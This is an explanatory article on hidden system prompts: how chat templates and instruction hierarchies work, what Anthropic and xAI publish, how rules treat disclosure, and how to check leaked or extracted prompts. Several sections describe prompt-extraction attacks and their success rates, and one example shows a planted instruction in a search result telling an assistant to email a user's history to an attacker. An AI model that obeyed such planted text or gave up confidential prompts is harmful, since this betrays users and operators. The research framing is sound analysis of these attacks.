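# Hidden system prompts and the behavior of AI assistants

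## What a system prompt is and why it complicates the study of AI assistants

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator of an AI assistant places before the user's first message to instruct or inform the model. It may give the assistant a name and tone, list its tools, state the date, forbid certain subjects or set out how to handle political ones. Some are long. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and public code repositories, and the nine that Anthropic had published for its Claude assistant averaged 11,714 characters. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct the model not to reveal them. A hidden prompt is any part of the system prompt that is not shown to the user or researcher.

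An assistant's behavior depends on both its system prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A company can change the prompt by editing text, without the further training needed to change the weights. xAI altered the instructions of its Grok assistant several times within one week of July 2025. So when an assistant flatters someone, refuses a request or leans to one political side, the cause may be a sentence that an employee added to the prompt a few days earlier, a tendency from training, or both.

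### From separate messages to one text

Training first produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the user supplies a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model adds more until it produces an end marker or runs out of room. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, explains that OpenAI fine-tunes its models on inputs formatted as conversations. In this format, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and the model writes only the assistant's messages.

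Even in a chat, the model continues a single text. The format that joins the separate messages into that text is called a chat template.

An invented cookware shop, Fennick, runs an assistant on its website with this hidden prompt: "You are the shopping assistant of Fennick Cookware. Answer in at most three sentences. When a Fennick product suits the customer's need, recommend it first." A customer types: "What should I buy for frying eggs?" The template combines the prompt and the question into one sequence. A marker opens the system message, Fennick's three sentences follow, and another marker closes it. The customer's question is enclosed in the same way, by markers that open and close the user's turn. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there: "A 24 cm non-stick pan is the easiest choice, and the Fennick Everyday is a good one.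 Keep the heat low so the coating lasts. Would you like help choosing a lid?" It then produces a closing marker and stops. The customer sees the question and the answer but not the 25 words of instruction that preceded them.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens, which each model learned in training. A template can also add its own text. The Qwen2.5 template, reproduced in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), includes a line telling the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it.

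Who writes the system prompt depends on how a message reaches the model. A consumer chat app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, comes with its maker's prompt, tools and settings. Developers and researchers who send messages through the API, a programming interface, can write the system prompt themselves or send none. Even then, OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API traffic and acknowledges that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. The app adds further layers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI points out that its specification covers the model and "not the entire product", which also includes custom instructions, memory and monitoring.

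### Why the system prompt outranks the user

After the template joins everything into one text, the wording alone doesn't determine how the model should respond if the customer writes "Forget Fennick, which brand is best?" The shop wants its own pan put first, and the customer wants a neutral comparison. Developers therefore use post-training to teach models an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the higher one prevails when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes deciding which instruction prevails from instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction.

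OpenAI's version has five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec* and nobody can override them. Below them stand system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, then the instructions of developers, then those of users, and at the bottom guidelines that mere context can displace. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. Text from tools, web pages and quotations carries no authority at all unless a higher instruction grants it some. (OpenAI keeps the word "system" for its own messages and calls Fennick's text a developer message. For anyone studying an assistant from outside, both are system prompt.)

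The ordering has two motives. The first is commercial control, since a business that builds on a model needs it to follow the business's instructions even when customers push against them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, gives the example of a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student, where the developer's instructions take precedence over the student's requests. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude to restrict users because it reasons that those who restrict them too much will lose out in an open market. The second motive is security. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example from Wallace and colleagues, whose 2024 work formalized the hierarchy. A user wants a basketball score, the assistant searches the web, and one of the search results contains a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. A model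 that gave equal weight to every sentence in its input might send the email.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) shows most clearly how a model acquires the ranking. The researchers took pairs of system and user prompts and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with their system prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model was meant to follow instructions as usual when the prompts did not conflict. When they did, it was meant to obey the system prompt and reject the conflicting part of the user's request, while still helping with the rest.

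Models tend to put the system prompt ahead of user requests, but this is not guaranteed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary between the two brittle, citing evaluations of proprietary models from 2024 and 2025 in which lower-priority user requests could override the system prompt. Newer models may fail at different rates. But the reasons OpenAI lists for gaps between its specification and its models' behavior are not specific to one generation: training lags behind the specification, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation, and may produce right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere. Neumann and colleagues also cite research in which models drift from their system prompts over many turns or when the instructions are complex.

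Researchers studying an assistant cannot assume that the model acted on a line just because it appears in the system prompt. Models learn to follow system prompts through training, so two models can receive Fennick's three sentences and follow them to different degrees.

### Three origins of a behavior

*Prompt-driven behavior* appears when the prompt contains a particular text and disappears when someone removes that text. For example, Fennick's assistant puts the Fennick pan first. If this behavior is prompt-driven, deleting the third sentence of the prompt will remove the brand name from the answer.

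A *trained disposition* is a tendency stored in the weights that the model shows, without being asked, across a stated range of prompts. The closing offer to help with a lid could be one. Fennick's prompt contains no request for it. If the same model also ends its replies with an offer under prompts from a bank, a school and a travel agency that contain no such request, the habit probably comes from training. Researchers need to state the range because they can't test every prompt. A disposition that holds across forty customer-service prompts might disappear under a prompt for writing poems.

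*Conditional behavior* is behavior that a model learned in training but shows only, or mainly, when given a certain kind of prompt. Suppose Fennick adds the line "The customer is 15 years old", and the assistant, which used to suggest flaming a dessert with brandy, now suggests baked apples. The line doesn't mention alcohol or fire. The model learned that caution in training, and the prompt triggered it. Real models have similar rules. OpenAI's specification, for example, allows rules to vary with the user's age, and its Under-18 Principles add safeguards for younger users.

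The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Deleting the line about the customer's age makes the assistant recommend brandy again, just as deleting the Fennick instruction makes it stop mentioning the pan, so a test that only deletes lines would classify both behaviors as prompt-driven. The two can be distinguished partly by the prompt's wording, since only the Fennick prompt spells out the behavior, and partly by giving the same line to a second model, which may still recommend brandy if it lacks the first model's safety training. Even the plainest prompt-driven behavior depends partly on the weights, because a base model without post-training might treat Fennick's instructions as the start of a web page and continue writing it.

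A customer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it came from the system prompt or the model's training. The model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution *P*(*y* | *s*, *u*; *w*), where *s* is the system prompt with anything the template adds, *u* is what the user wrote and *w* is the model's weights. The customer knows only *u* and a single draw of *y*, and many combinations of *s* and *w* make that answer likely. The Fennick pan may have come first because the system prompt required it. The model's training text might have been full of praise for Fennick, in which case other shops' assistants would recommend it too. Or post-training might have taught the model to favor the house brand whenever a system prompt names a shop, even without an instruction to do so. Repeating the question shows how often the recommendation occurs, but it doesn't identify *s* or *w*. Asking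 the assistant for its reasons doesn't settle the matter either, because the reply would come from the same unseen prompt and the same weights.

### What users know about the hidden part

Whether people actually credit the model with what its prompt produced is a separate, psychological question, and there is limited evidence on it. The closest study is *Who Controls the Conversation?*, which Neumann and colleagues presented at CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Besides sorting their 1,309 prompts by topic, they surveyed 109 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The respondents lived in 19 countries, with 28.4% in the United Kingdom and 27.5% in the United States. All were fluent in English and had used conversational AI before, and 44% used it daily or more.

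The survey first explained that system prompts are hidden from users but influence the answers, and then asked respondents whether they had already known about them. Of the 109 respondents, 43.1% had known, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and 11.9% had been unaware. Respondents next saw definitions of seven topics that system prompts cover, each with a real line from the prompt of Grok 3 or Claude Opus 4. One Claude line called for a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in emotional conversations, and one Grok line encouraged well-substantiated claims even when they were politically incorrect.

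Nearly all respondents (98.2%) saw benefits in system prompts, mainly for safety and accuracy, and 83.5% saw risks, chiefly biased worldviews. Respondents were most comfortable with prompts about safety and compliance and least comfortable with prompts that assign the AI a role. About 89% wanted transparency, at least in certain situations, although 72.5% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8.3% wanted to edit it freely.

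None of these figures measures whether users attribute behavior caused by the system prompt to the model itself. That idea comes from the paper's background discussion, where Neumann and colleagues write that users "may then attribute" such behaviors to inherent model characteristics. This is a reasonable supposition, and they phrase it as one. Testing it would mean showing people answers that a known prompt had or had not produced and asking them where the behavior came from, which the survey did not do. The abstract goes further and describes users as "unaware" of the mechanism, but 88% of respondents said they had known about or suspected it. That figure probably overstates awareness. People can easily recall having suspected something just after reading an explanation of it, and a sample of frequent AI users, mostly from Western countries, will know more than the public at large. The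 survey also recorded only the preferences people stated, not how they would act.

People can know that a hidden prompt exists without knowing what it did. One respondent described becoming curious about the system prompt whenever the AI refused an innocent request. That suspicion is sensible but could easily be wrong, because refusals also come from training.

Even people who write a system prompt themselves can misjudge its effects. In an online experiment for *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn had people design a chatbot through its system prompt and judge how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyze. The researchers compared these judgments with activity inside the model, which predicts behavior imperfectly, so the result is better evidence of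 people's expectations than of how the finished chatbots talked. Still, Fennick's customer, who sees none of the prompt, has less to go on than participants who could see all of it.

To separate the effects of the model from those of the system prompt, an investigator has to change one and hold the other fixed, by testing the same model with a different prompt or a different model with the same prompt.

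## Reading the prompts that developers publish

Either test requires the text of the prompt, which is easiest to get from the developer. Few developers publish the prompts for their chat apps. Anthropic keeps a dated public archive for Claude, and xAI keeps a less dependable one for Grok. OpenAI and Mistral publish the prompts for their coding tools.

### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic first published its chat prompts in late August 2024, for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that all three prompts were dated 12 July 2024. VentureBeat reported that Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, had promised to log future changes to the default prompts of Claude.ai and the mobile apps.

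Anthropic's *System prompts* was originally one long page with the changes between versions in bold. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had split the page into an index and a page for each model. Earlier versions of the prompts remain online. For example, the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026.

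These pages show only part of what Claude receives. The current edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* includes a warning that an earlier edition lacked: for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other versions, which are not public. A researcher who watches Claude search the web therefore won't find the version used in that chat in the archive.

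The published prompts leave out other text too. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 for an exact copy of its tool descriptions. Claude listed 23 tools, from web search to a recipe display, and Anthropic publishes none of their descriptions. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 also names six reminders that Anthropic may insert during a conversation, for instance when a program called a classifier flags certain content, but it doesn't include their wording. The published text also contains a blank that the app fills with the current date and time.

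Anthropic does not publish the system prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, so outsiders can miss large changes to them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt because its newest models work better with a shorter one. Outsiders know of the cut from an employee's remarks, since there are no published versions to compare.

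The published prompts also do not apply to the API. In its own tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude.ai prompt than through the API without a system prompt.

### xAI's repository

xAI started publishing in May 2025, after an incident that it blamed on an unauthorized edit. It promised to post Grok's prompts from then on at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of The Verge's report, described xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies with public system prompts. Yet in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its "user-facing chat systems".

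xAI describes the repository's contents as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. The chat assistant is a user-facing chat system, so xAI counts as a publisher, which contradicts Willison's wording. According to *grok-prompts*, an entry in SourcePulse's directory of open-source projects, the repository was still public in 2026 and contained template files for the main assistant, search summaries and a feature called "Grok Explain".

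xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but its record of doing so is poor. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the published history. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates.

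xAI did record other edits that week. Neumann and colleagues traced several of them in the prompt for the "Ask Grok" function. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged well-substantiated claims even if they were politically incorrect. On 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it removed a passage about dry humor and vulgarity, and added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. So the public history for July 2025 is detailed and still omits the text that xAI itself held responsible.

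It is unclear whether xAI has since automated the process. Anyone who uses the repository should compare the date of its latest change with the date of the behavior in question. A line's absence from the repository is only weak evidence that Grok never received it.

### Open coding tools, closed chat apps

OpenAI does the opposite of Anthropic. It does not publish ChatGPT's prompt, but it publishes the source code of Codex, its coding agent, including the base instructions for particular models. In April 2026, Willison quoted the instructions for GPT-5.5, which include a now well-known ban on irrelevant talk of goblins and raccoons. The source code also shows when a text reaches the model, which a system prompt on a web page would not. Version 0.128.0 of Codex, released the same month, included two prompt files that the program automatically injects at the end of a turn, so that the model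 keeps working toward a goal or stops when its budget runs out.

OpenAI sometimes describes ChatGPT's instructions without publishing them. When it launched study mode in July 2025, it explained that the feature ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and scientists, and listed what they were meant to encourage. Willison got the wording by asking the model for it.

Mistral released its coding agent, Vibe, in December 2025 under an open-source license, with the main prompts in separate text files. Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, is also open source. The best evidence on the chat apps of Google, Meta and Mistral is Willison's statement of April 2026, which implies that none of them had a public prompt. He overlooked or discounted xAI, so his count may not be fully reliable.

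These coding prompts are deployed and worth reading, but they don't apply to a chat app, even one that runs the same model.

### What official rules require

A US federal rule refers to system prompts by what they do, though it is weaker than some descriptions suggest. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in government. In December Russell Vought (2025) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to carry out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch. Under his memo, contracts for language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

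Agencies request information from vendors at two levels. The minimum level applies to every purchase and covers an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts belong to the "enhanced" level, which an agency may choose if its planned use calls for more assurance. The agency can then ask for the instructions that govern how the model answers, especially where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask resellers about any system prompt they have added.

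Disclosure under the memo goes only to the agency, not to the public. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Neumann and colleagues refer to jurisdictions that require vendors to disclose system prompts. If they mean the American rule, it would be more accurate to say that it allows agencies to request disclosure.

One phrase in the memo could still encourage a vendor to publish its prompts. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor might argue that an instruction anyone can read meets that condition, but Vought doesn't address this.

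Agencies have begun to apply the memo, and the Department of Energy (2026) made it part of mandatory procurement policy in May. Critics at Lawfare object that vendors have too much freedom over what they submit and are allowed to evaluate themselves. They also criticize a "free pass" for existing contracts, which is a little harsh because, under the memo, agencies should amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

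Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to the companies that build on their models. Neither article requires a company to publish its system prompt.

### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

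Because so little compels companies to disclose their prompts, disclosure depends on what they think they gain or lose. Their reasons for secrecy are mostly practical. Neumann and colleagues list preventing prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in the text a model reads), protecting proprietary methods, keeping guardrails consistent, and keeping users from learning the safety rules and finding ways around them.

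Anthropic's archive is some evidence against the worry that publishing prompts helps attackers. Its public prompt for Opus 5 includes rules on weapons, malware and self-harm, and even an instruction to judge a series of small requests as a whole. Anthropic has published prompts for more than two years, and presumably would have stopped if it thought this gave attackers a serious advantage. This isn't evidence about the parts it withholds, which may be more useful to attackers, or about the risk to trade secrets.

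Igor Babuschkin of xAI argued for disclosure, saying that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Willison, a developer, said after finding signs of a hidden prompt in OpenAI's API that he would be much more comfortable with such a prompt if he knew exactly what it contained. There is also a democratic argument. As Neumann and colleagues point out, system prompts are in ordinary language, so people without technical training could examine whose values they express, which nobody can do with a list of weights. VentureBeat cautioned that access helps only as far as people understand the rules.

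For research, old versions of a prompt matter at least as much as the current one. Someone who investigates an odd answer three months later needs the prompt that was in use when the assistant gave it. Because both versions were still available, Neumann and colleagues could show that Anthropic went within months from permitting some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to prohibiting graphic content of that kind.

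### Comparing two versions

Claude Opus 5 is a convenient example. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the Indonesian edition of its prompt page, contains three full versions in English, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. Two versions for the same model are better to compare than prompts for two different models, because different models also have different weights.

Readers can track changes to a published prompt by first saving the text and noting the date. Adding ".md" to the address of an Anthropic documentation page returns it as plain text, without menus. Readers can then split the page into one file per dated entry and run a diff, a program that marks what the second of two texts adds or omits. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, automated the comparison with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. He stored each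 prompt as a revision and back-dated it to match Anthropic's entry. Git can then list the revisions, compare any two, and show which revision introduced a given line.

When two versions of a system prompt are compared, both copies should come from the same kind of source. Comparing a leaked copy of one version with a published copy of another would mix Anthropic's edits with differences between the sources. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses a leaked copy.

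The reader then has to sort the edits. Many are routine, such as new product names or a change from "judgement" to "judgment", and others only look new because a passage has moved. To produce his own summaries, Willison gives a language model the diff and both complete texts so that it can check whether an apparent addition was already in the earlier version. He uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna because material in Claude's system prompt might influence how Claude summarizes it.

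The main changes in the Opus 5 prompt are these:

| Part of the prompt | 24 July to 30 October | 30 October to 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Newer models; voice mode | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1; "LLM R&D" disappears from the areas where Fable has extra safeguards |
| Children's medicines | New section: take doses from the product label and never from memory | No change |
| Writing style | New rules for plain prose; no quoting users back to themselves unless they ask | No change |
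| Emotional distress | New rules against amplifying negative feelings and against safety assessment questions | No change |
| Politics | New rules for treating politicians and parties alike; no voting answers based on a user's party or other characteristics | New rules for helping people decide how to vote: Claude may name a fitting candidate but not a party, and doesn't fill out ballots |

A comparison like this shows that the published text had no section on children's medicines in its July entry but had one in its October entry. The dates should also be treated with care because they are Anthropic's own labels. The first prompts in the archive were dated July 2024, but the public couldn't read them there until late August.

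The entries may also be incomplete. The July text presents Fable 5 as the most recent public Fable model. Fable 5.1 was out by 2 September, but the next entry for Opus 5 is from 30 October. Either Opus 5 worked from an outdated product list for about two months, or Anthropic edited the prompt without adding an entry, and the page doesn't show which.

Deletions are especially easy to misread. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after a single warning, using the end_conversation tool. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool, and GPT-5.6 Luna summarized the change as a replacement of the old procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described rules that required several attempts to redirect the conversation and then a clear warning before using it. It said these rules were in a separate block after the core prompt. A model's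 account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one was specific and differed from the old text, so Anthropic had probably revised the instruction and moved it out of public view.

The reasons for a change are even harder to recover. A long new section in the Fable 5.1 prompt forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics. Music publishers had sued Anthropic days earlier, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Breunig (2025) similarly traced a rule against flattery in the Claude Sonnet 4 prompt to OpenAI's trouble with a sycophantic model about a month before. Both guesses are plausible, but the Opus 5 entries show the limits of inferring reasons from timing. The rules on politicians appeared four days before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but the advice on helping people decide how to vote appeared six days after the polls closed, too late for that election.

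A change in a published prompt doesn't establish that the model's behavior changed. Opus 5 may have declined to give children's doses from memory all along, or it may still give them despite the new section. The prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and the prompt for Opus 4.7 did not. Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit of using them. By July 2026 the same instruction was in the prompt for Opus 5. The prompts are consistent with the habit having faded and come back, or with it never having gone away.

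Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do. Published prompts let outsiders run such tests. They can send the same questions to Opus 5 through the API, once with the July prompt and once with the October prompt, and compare the answers. Their copy of the chat app will still lack the tool descriptions and the unpublished blocks, which are available only from leaks and whatever users can get the model to repeat.

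## Checking leaked and extracted prompts

A hidden prompt usually becomes public because the model repeats it. The prompt comes at the start of the text the model continues, and post-training has taught the model to do what users ask. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this instruction-following as the main reason prompt extraction works. To measure how often it works, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, gave eleven models known prompts and tried to extract them. They counted an attempt as successful if their best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that standard, they recovered 86% of the prompts they had given GPT-4, for less than a dollar each.

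Those models are old, but telling a newer one to keep its prompt secret does little. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scored how closely the meaning of each extracted text matched the real prompt, with 1 for a perfect match. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score only from 0.72 to 0.68.

A model can also invent a prompt. Zheng and colleagues claimed success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but they classed only 2% of the results as verbatim text. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases, and 68% gave little more than a name and general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' APIs, and API requests don't have to include a system prompt. Some of the vaguer results may therefore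 describe trained behavior rather than a hidden prompt.

Software that runs on the user's computer is a more exact source. Claude Code sends its instructions from the user's machine, and Willison intercepted them there in October 2025. Others have unpacked the program's files and read the prompts directly. Text found in a program file is not something the model made up when asked for its prompt, but it may be incomplete. The program can assemble the final prompt from several pieces during use, and the company's servers can add text that never passes through the user's machine. An old copy of the program also contains an old prompt.

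Volunteers gather the results of both methods in public collections on GitHub. Readers often can't tell how or when a prompt was obtained, or whether anyone shortened or reformatted it. An assistant with web search may also find one of these copies when asked about its prompt and present it as its own.

### What the collections contain

In June and July 2026, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis merged four of these collections for *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), producing a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 after allowing for near-duplicates. Thirty-one of the prompts are copies of ones that Anthropic published itself rather than leaks, so the researchers could compare the published text with a leaked version for five Claude models.

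| Model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Published wording that recurs in the leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

For the last column, Patsakis and colleagues split the published text into overlapping sequences of five words and counted how many appear word for word in the leaked file. One altered word breaks up to five sequences, so 76% doesn't mean a quarter of the rules were missing. They flagged Sonnet 4.6 as an outlier but did not explain why. The leaked text could come from another date or from one of the unpublished versions that Anthropic uses in chats with web search, or the model may have paraphrased.

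The high overlap in the other four pairs is good evidence that those leaked files include Anthropic's real text, but it supports only the part that was already public. The remaining 17,000 words or so have no official counterpart. It is unlikely that someone forged that much text about tools for several models, but a passage somewhere in it could plausibly be garbled or outdated.

The leaked prompts also differ from the published ones in content. Safety rules make up 34.5% of the published prompts on average and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while the share for tool instructions rises from 17.1% to 57.2%. The leaked prompts still contain more text on safety because they are much longer overall. It works out at roughly 1,800 words in a typical leaked prompt, compared with 1,060 in a typical published one.

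Across the corpus, about 58% of the classified words concern tools and about 5% concern safety. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. This is convincing as a description of what the prompts spend their words on, but word counts don't measure influence, and the researchers acknowledge that a single sentence can be decisive. The corpus also mixes chat apps with coding agents, whose prompts are more than 80% about tools.

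These percentages come from a program that assigns each paragraph to the category with the most matching keywords. In a test on 48 paragraphs, it matched the answer key on 35, including four of six for tools and four of six for safety. The answer key came from another keyword count, so even that score is uncertain. Errors of this size probably wouldn't reverse a gap of 58% to 5%, but both numbers are approximate.

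Leaked prompts are a poor basis for tracking changes over time. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average between one published Claude Sonnet prompt and the next. In a series made up only of leaked Claude prompts, the average was about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the gap to instability in the leaks. That probably explains part of it, but the leaked texts are also more than six times as long, so the same rate of editing would change about 9,000 words. The tool instructions, which Anthropic leaves out of the published prompts, may also change faster. Without dated official copies, nobody can separate Anthropic's edits from differences in how people captured the text.

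### Testing a candidate text

Suppose a customer posts what they say is the hidden prompt of Fennick, the cookware shop. The text has the three real sentences and a fourth, "Never name a competitor." Nobody outside the shop knows which sentences are genuine.

The easiest check is to repeat the extraction, each time in a new conversation with memory and web search turned off. In the same conversation, the model could copy its earlier answer. Invented details tend to vary more between attempts than real text does, so a sentence that appears in only one attempt out of ten is probably invented.

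Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on how well it agreed with the others. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction was genuine more than nine times out of ten for every model they plotted except the small Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%. Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between how well attempts agreed with each other and how close they were to the real prompt.

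Agreement among repeated answers still doesn't prove that the text is the system prompt. The answers are draws from the same distribution *P*(*y* | *s*, *u*; *w*), and if they agree, that distribution gives one text a high probability. The text may come from the system prompt *s*, or just as well from the weights *w*. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, eleven named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. Six of these never named the right one, however the researchers asked. The encouraging figures above all come from tests in which the researchers had supplied a prompt, so there was always a real text to find. Zheng and colleagues concede that when there is no known text to compare, their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

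Repeated extractions can also consistently omit the same text. In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and translated the results back into English. The versions agreed with one another, but they had one extra sentence and lacked three compared with a Claude 3 prompt that an Anthropic employee had posted earlier that month. The missing sentences concerned helping with views that Claude disagrees with, stereotyping and controversial topics, so a researcher using the extracted versions to study Claude's politics would have missed the relevant part. Because the versions agreed across languages, Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had updated the prompt in between. But the versions would also agree if the model always left those sentences out, or if Sonnet's prompt had never contained them.

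Captures by people who worked separately are better evidence than repeats by one person, but they are scarce. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, 341 of the 407 files have no near-duplicate in any of the four collections. The researchers count agreement between collections as a sign of a faithful copy, but files can also agree because one volunteer copied another's. The best evidence is two captures made by different methods. Zheng and colleagues got Claude Code to extract the prompt of its Explore subagent, a helper that may read files but not change them, and compared it with the text that others had found in the program's package. The two texts had a similarity score of 0.94 and contained the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files. A prompt the model had invented would be unlikely to match the program file so closely.

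A leaked or extracted prompt should be compared with anything the developer has published. Willison (2025) did this with a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The leaked copy began with the same material as Anthropic's published version and continued with instructions for tools, including 6,471 tokens about search. If the developer hasn't published the prompt, a description of the feature still helps. Willison tried several ways of extracting ChatGPT's study mode prompt and got the same result each time. That result also fits OpenAI's account of what the feature should do, such as encouraging active participation.

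When a product is open source, researchers can measure how much an extraction loses by comparing it with the true source text. Zheng and colleagues did this and found similarity scores of 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex, so success with one product doesn't predict success with another. An extraction can also score high while lacking a decisive line, because two texts on the same subjects come out as similar. And a model may have learned a published prompt in training, so a match with the official text doesn't establish that the model is using it now.

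A match between the candidate text and the assistant's behavior is less likely to be a coincidence if only that text would lead us to expect the behavior. If Fennick's supposed fourth sentence is real, the assistant shouldn't name another brand even when a customer asks for one. If it does name one, the sentence is either fake or being ignored. A refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might be reluctant to advertise a shop's rivals even without such an instruction.

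The best predictions involve details the model could hardly have got elsewhere. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, this happened after Claude's training cutoff. If Opus 5 gives those dates with web search turned off, and the user hasn't mentioned them, it almost certainly has the notice in its prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which Claude declines to draw a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the request from the example, the model offered the axolotl in nearly the same words. Each such success confirms only the passage tested.

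The last check is a statistical test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues published in 2025 and Kröger and Barkett described later that year in *Don't Change My View*. The test is meant to determine from a system's answers whether the system uses a particular prompt, a task called prompt membership inference.

The researcher puts *n* questions to Fennick's assistant and collects *k* answers to each. The same underlying model then answers the same questions, also *k* times each, with the candidate prompt. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If μ₁ is the average vector of the first set and μ₂ that of the second, the test computes their cosine similarity:

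*s*(obs) = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

To find out how often chance alone would produce a similarity this low, the researcher pools the 2*k* answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups of *k*, and computes the similarity again. After *N* such shuffles, *p* is the share in which the similarity was *s*(obs) or lower. If both sets came from the same prompt, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so *p* is unlikely to be small. A *p* below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, indicates that the prompts differ.

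Kröger and Barkett used the test to detect political and religious additions to prompts. Across all their runs, it detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones. Most of these prompts were short and artificial. The exception was the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4. The test made no mistakes in 50 runs on that prompt, but all the altered runs used the same alteration.

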